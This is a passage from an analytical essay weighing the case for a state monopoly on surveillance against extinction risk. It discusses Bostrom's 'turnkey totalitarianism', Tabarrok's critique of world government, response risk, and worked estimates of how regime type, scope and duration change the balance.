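This also limits Huemer's argument from 100 trillion future lives. If those lives are a reason to prevent extinction, they are equally a reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, because the same people would have to live under it. They support the monopoly only to the extent that extinction is more likely than permanent tyranny, or worse.

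### Building the system in calm or in panic

Bostrom doubts that a country could safely wait for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system. He argues that something like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, while the warning might come only days before an attack. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

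He admits that this is "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may turn on only with a warrant. Sanchez warns that such cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful a tool if the wrong people ever controlled them.

He argues, however, that a project with a serious risk of totalitarianism would not necessarily make totalitarianism more likely than it would be without the project. If careful people build a surveillance system in calm times, they may prevent less careful people from building a worse one in a crisis. A government without a surveillance system might also resort to imprisoning people in advance, based on unreliable signs that they had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city.

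Whether building the system in calm is safer than waiting depends on how likely a panic is. Suppose a system built in calm has a 3 per cent chance of turning into a tyranny, and one built in panic has a 30 per cent chance. A country that builds early takes the 3 per cent risk for certain, while a country that waits faces the 30 per cent risk only if a panic happens. Building early therefore reduces the chance of tyranny only if the chance of a panic is above 10 per cent.

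The chance of catastrophe in the running example is only 2 per cent, so on that figure alone it would be better to wait. But smaller attacks cause panics too. The attacks of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, and 45 days later President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. The chance of a panic could easily exceed 10 per cent over a century, though most panics lead to something far milder than a Panopticon.

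The greater difficulty is that building the system in calm times does not prevent a later panic. The system would miss some attackers, and a frightened government could then switch on all of its surveillance in an afternoon instead of spending years building it. Building early works only if the system's safeguards survive the crisis. A system on standby might also perform badly, because its software would have little practice at telling attackers from harmless hobbyists, and engineers could hardly confirm that it missed only one attempt in a million without using it on the public.

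Bostrom supports his doubts about waiting with the history of the Cold War, when the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament despite decades under the threat of nuclear war. That history is good evidence about agreements between states but weaker evidence about domestic surveillance. Bostrom himself notes that governments are getting better at watching their own citizens much faster than they are getting better at cooperating with each other. If that continues, a state that waits will already have many of the cameras and much of the software by the time it decides to build the system, so it will need less time to finish it.

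### Are states the greater danger?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that Bostrom's remedy would increase the risk of catastrophe. States have caused the man-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. Tabarrok's examples include the Mongol conquests, which may have killed over 10 per cent of the world's people, as well as the Thirty Years War and the Khmer Rouge. Many of the worst killings took place within a state's own borders, so uniting the world under one government would not have prevented them.

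Tabarrok thinks a world surveillance state would be dangerous even if its leaders sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophe. They would have to stay in power to do so, which would give them reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and hold back any invention that might enrich a rival group. They would also want better weapons than anyone else, so they would look for the technologies they were supposed to suppress while stopping other people from developing defenses.

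If he is right, F in the rule is too large. Suppose a third of the tyrannies that the monopoly adds would kill people on a catastrophic scale. The monopoly would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 point instead of 1.5, and it would be the better choice only if tyranny, not counting those killings, were less than two thirds as bad as a catastrophe.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems. Until now only states have been able to kill on this scale, so we can't learn from it what individuals would do with the same ability. Much of the danger of tyranny also exists under the default, since the Khmer Rouge became tyrannical without a monopoly on advanced technology or a camera network. And Tabarrok argues against a world government that watches everybody, but accepts that moderately stricter policing of nuclear weapons and other risky technologies could bring real gains.

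His own remedy is faster and broader research, on the assumption that every dangerous technology has an antidote. Suppose a weapon arrives in year 10 and its antidote in year 20, so people are exposed for ten years. If all research went twice as fast, the two would arrive in years 5 and 10, and people would be exposed for only five years. More researchers working at once would also make it more likely that the antidote arrived before the weapon or at the same time.

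But an antidote protects nobody until factories have produced it and people have received it. If production and distribution took three years however fast the research went, faster research would cut the exposure only from 13 years to 8. The assumption that an antidote always exists is also doubtful. Tabarrok suggests explosion-resistant buildings and more dispersed settlement as protection against easy nuclear weapons, but an attacker could act within an afternoon, while rebuilding the world's cities that way would take decades.

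### What happens when the best case fails?

The proposal is easiest to defend if honest people run the system, it catches nearly every attacker, the public has agreed to it and it covers the whole world. Even then, it would have drawbacks. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to develop unconventional ideas, and that surveillance makes their thinking more conventional. Governments might also neglect vaccines and other defences if they believed surveillance would stop every attack.

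Each part of the ideal can fail in its own way:

- *If some of the operators are dishonest*, the system becomes a tool for keeping them in power. People who wanted to cause great harm would also have a new target, because a job inside the surveillance agency might serve them better than a weapon.
- *If the system misses many attackers*, the protection shrinks but the danger of tyranny does not, because software that overlooks half of all bomb-makers can still find most of a protest movement. In the running example, if the monopoly prevented only half as many catastrophes, it would win only if tyranny were less than half as bad as catastrophe.
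- *If the public has not agreed*, enforcement needs more coercion from the start, and more people will try to evade it.
- *If some countries stay out*, attackers can work there and release a pathogen that crosses every border.

If each of the four conditions had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 per cent. The conditions may also conflict. Some countries would probably vote against the system, so a programme that covered everyone would have to override them.

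Defenders of surveillance can reply that even an imperfect system may be worth having, because attackers might overestimate it and give up, or lose time and recruits trying to avoid it. They can also reply that most people in Britain have become used to street cameras and might get used to more. Both replies are reasonable, but the more easily people get used to surveillance, the less likely they are to object when a government expands it. Most of the risk of totalitarianism appears only when surveillance covers nearly everyone, and watching the staff of a few hundred laboratories creates almost none.

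### The danger of the response

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the possibility that people who study catastrophes will recommend remedies that do more harm than good. They trace this risk partly to the field's values. Its most influential works treat a vast, technologically advanced future as so valuable that losing it would be an immense moral disaster, even if nobody died. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people share this view. They also point out that the field's researchers are concentrated in a few elite universities and depend heavily on very rich donors.

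This criticism is about who chooses the values of C and T in the rule. Those values are moral judgements, and a refugee from a police state might choose very different ones from a virologist. Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse group of researchers and democratic deliberation about which risks to accept. This would make the decision more legitimate, though a public that had just suffered an attack might choose harsher surveillance than any philosopher has proposed.

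Critics who treat Bostrom as an advocate of mass surveillance are often told they have misread him. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* insists that Bostrom claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a technology let one malicious person start a pandemic and kill billions. As a reading of Bostrom's paper, this is largely correct, since he gives no overall verdict.

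Some critics answer that Bostrom's intentions matter less than how people will use his work. He published the paper in a policy journal, and it opens with a list of policy implications. One is that a general defence against such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. An official looking for a justification could quote that line and leave out the qualifications.

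This risk is real, but it concerns how people publicise the argument and doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. The harm from a bad response is also already part of R in the rule, so it is a reason to estimate R generously but not to reject every monopoly.

### If nobody can defend against the weapon

Some people who expect AI to make cheap, unstoppable weapons possible think concentrated power is unavoidable and less frightening than it sounds. They argue that if attack is far easier than defence, the mutual deterrence that has restrained nuclear states will fail as more groups arm themselves. Somebody would then have to keep the weapons from spreading, and whoever did so would have far more power than everyone else.

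They then argue that ordinary people might still live well. AI could make the world so rich that a ruler could support everyone at little cost, which resembles Bostrom's point about invulnerable rulers. They add that if several people share control, just one who cares about the public could protect it by threatening to use the weapons against any of the others who tried to harm it, much as North Korea deters the United States.

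The number of rulers therefore matters a great deal. If each ruler has an independent 30 per cent chance of being willing to defend the public, a group of ten has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one who is. The chances may well not be independent, because people who seize power together tend to choose colleagues like themselves.

More rulers also mean more people who might use the weapons. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will is nearly 10 per cent. The arrangement protects people from tyranny by letting the defender threaten catastrophe, which brings back some of the danger that the monopoly was meant to remove.

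Wealth would not protect people from a ruler who wants them to suffer, either. Althaus worries about sadists and fanatics who might use powerful AI to serve their beliefs instead of questioning them. In a pilot survey, he found that 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it, but the result is a reason to doubt that every ruler would leave the public in comfort.

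### Which government, how many and for how long?

The answer depends first on who already governs. In an established democracy, the monopoly might raise the chance of tyranny by 1.5 percentage points. If that tyranny would last 40 years, the expected harm is 0.6 years of oppression (0.015 × 40). In a dictatorship, the monopoly can instead prolong the existing tyranny. If it halved the regime's yearly chance of falling from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the regime's average remaining life would rise from 20 to 40 years, adding 20 years of oppression. By this measure, the same equipment does over 30 times as much harm in the dictatorship. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures from the research institute V-Dem cited by 80,000 Hours, so a programme that gave every government surveillance tools would strengthen many tyrants.

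In a third case, a fragile democracy, R could be several times higher than in an established one. With a rise of 5 points, the monopoly would be the better option only if tyranny were less than 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe.

A world government changes the calculation more than anything else. A tyranny in one country has neighbours that may defeat it, shelter its exiles or show its people a better way to live. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, points out that a world tyranny would have no rival to overthrow it or set an example, and could therefore last longer than any so far. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody could escape a world government's policies by moving. Caplan's two conditional estimates, 0.1 and 25 per cent, are guesses, but they differ by a factor of 250, which would outweigh almost any plausible change in the other terms.

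Unfortunately, the technologies that most justify a monopoly also most justify making it global. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, even one country without controls could cause disaster. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He suggests that one dominant superpower might be able to impose controls in an emergency, which would avoid a formal world government but leave the rest of humanity with no say over that superpower.

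National surveillance systems under common standards, as with nuclear inspections, would be less dangerous than a single global system. A captured government could oppress its own people but could not use other countries' cameras. Attackers would look for the country with the weakest controls, so this is a reasonable compromise for weapons that need rare materials but a poor one for weapons that don't.

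Both risks also accumulate over time. *The Time of Perils* (2025) cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century, from all causes. If that risk never fell, the cumulative risk would reach 84 per cent over 1,000 years. A monopoly that added 1.5 points to the chance of tyranny each century would add about 14 points over the same period. If the danger is permanent and requires permanent surveillance, both cumulative risks keep growing.

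If the danger is temporary, a monopoly that people can dismantle looks much better. Suppose most of the risk falls in the 20 years before good vaccines and air filters become common. A system that ran only for those years might provide 1 of the 1.5 points of protection but add only a fifth of the tyranny risk, or 0.3 points. It would be worth having if tyranny were less than 3.3 times as bad as catastrophe, while a system that ran all century would be worth having only if tyranny were less bad than catastrophe.

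That advantage disappears if the government can keep the system by claiming that the danger has not passed. Equipment that wears out is better protection than an expiry date in law, because the government has to buy new cameras to continue the surveillance, whereas it could ignore an expiry date by leaving the old cameras in place.
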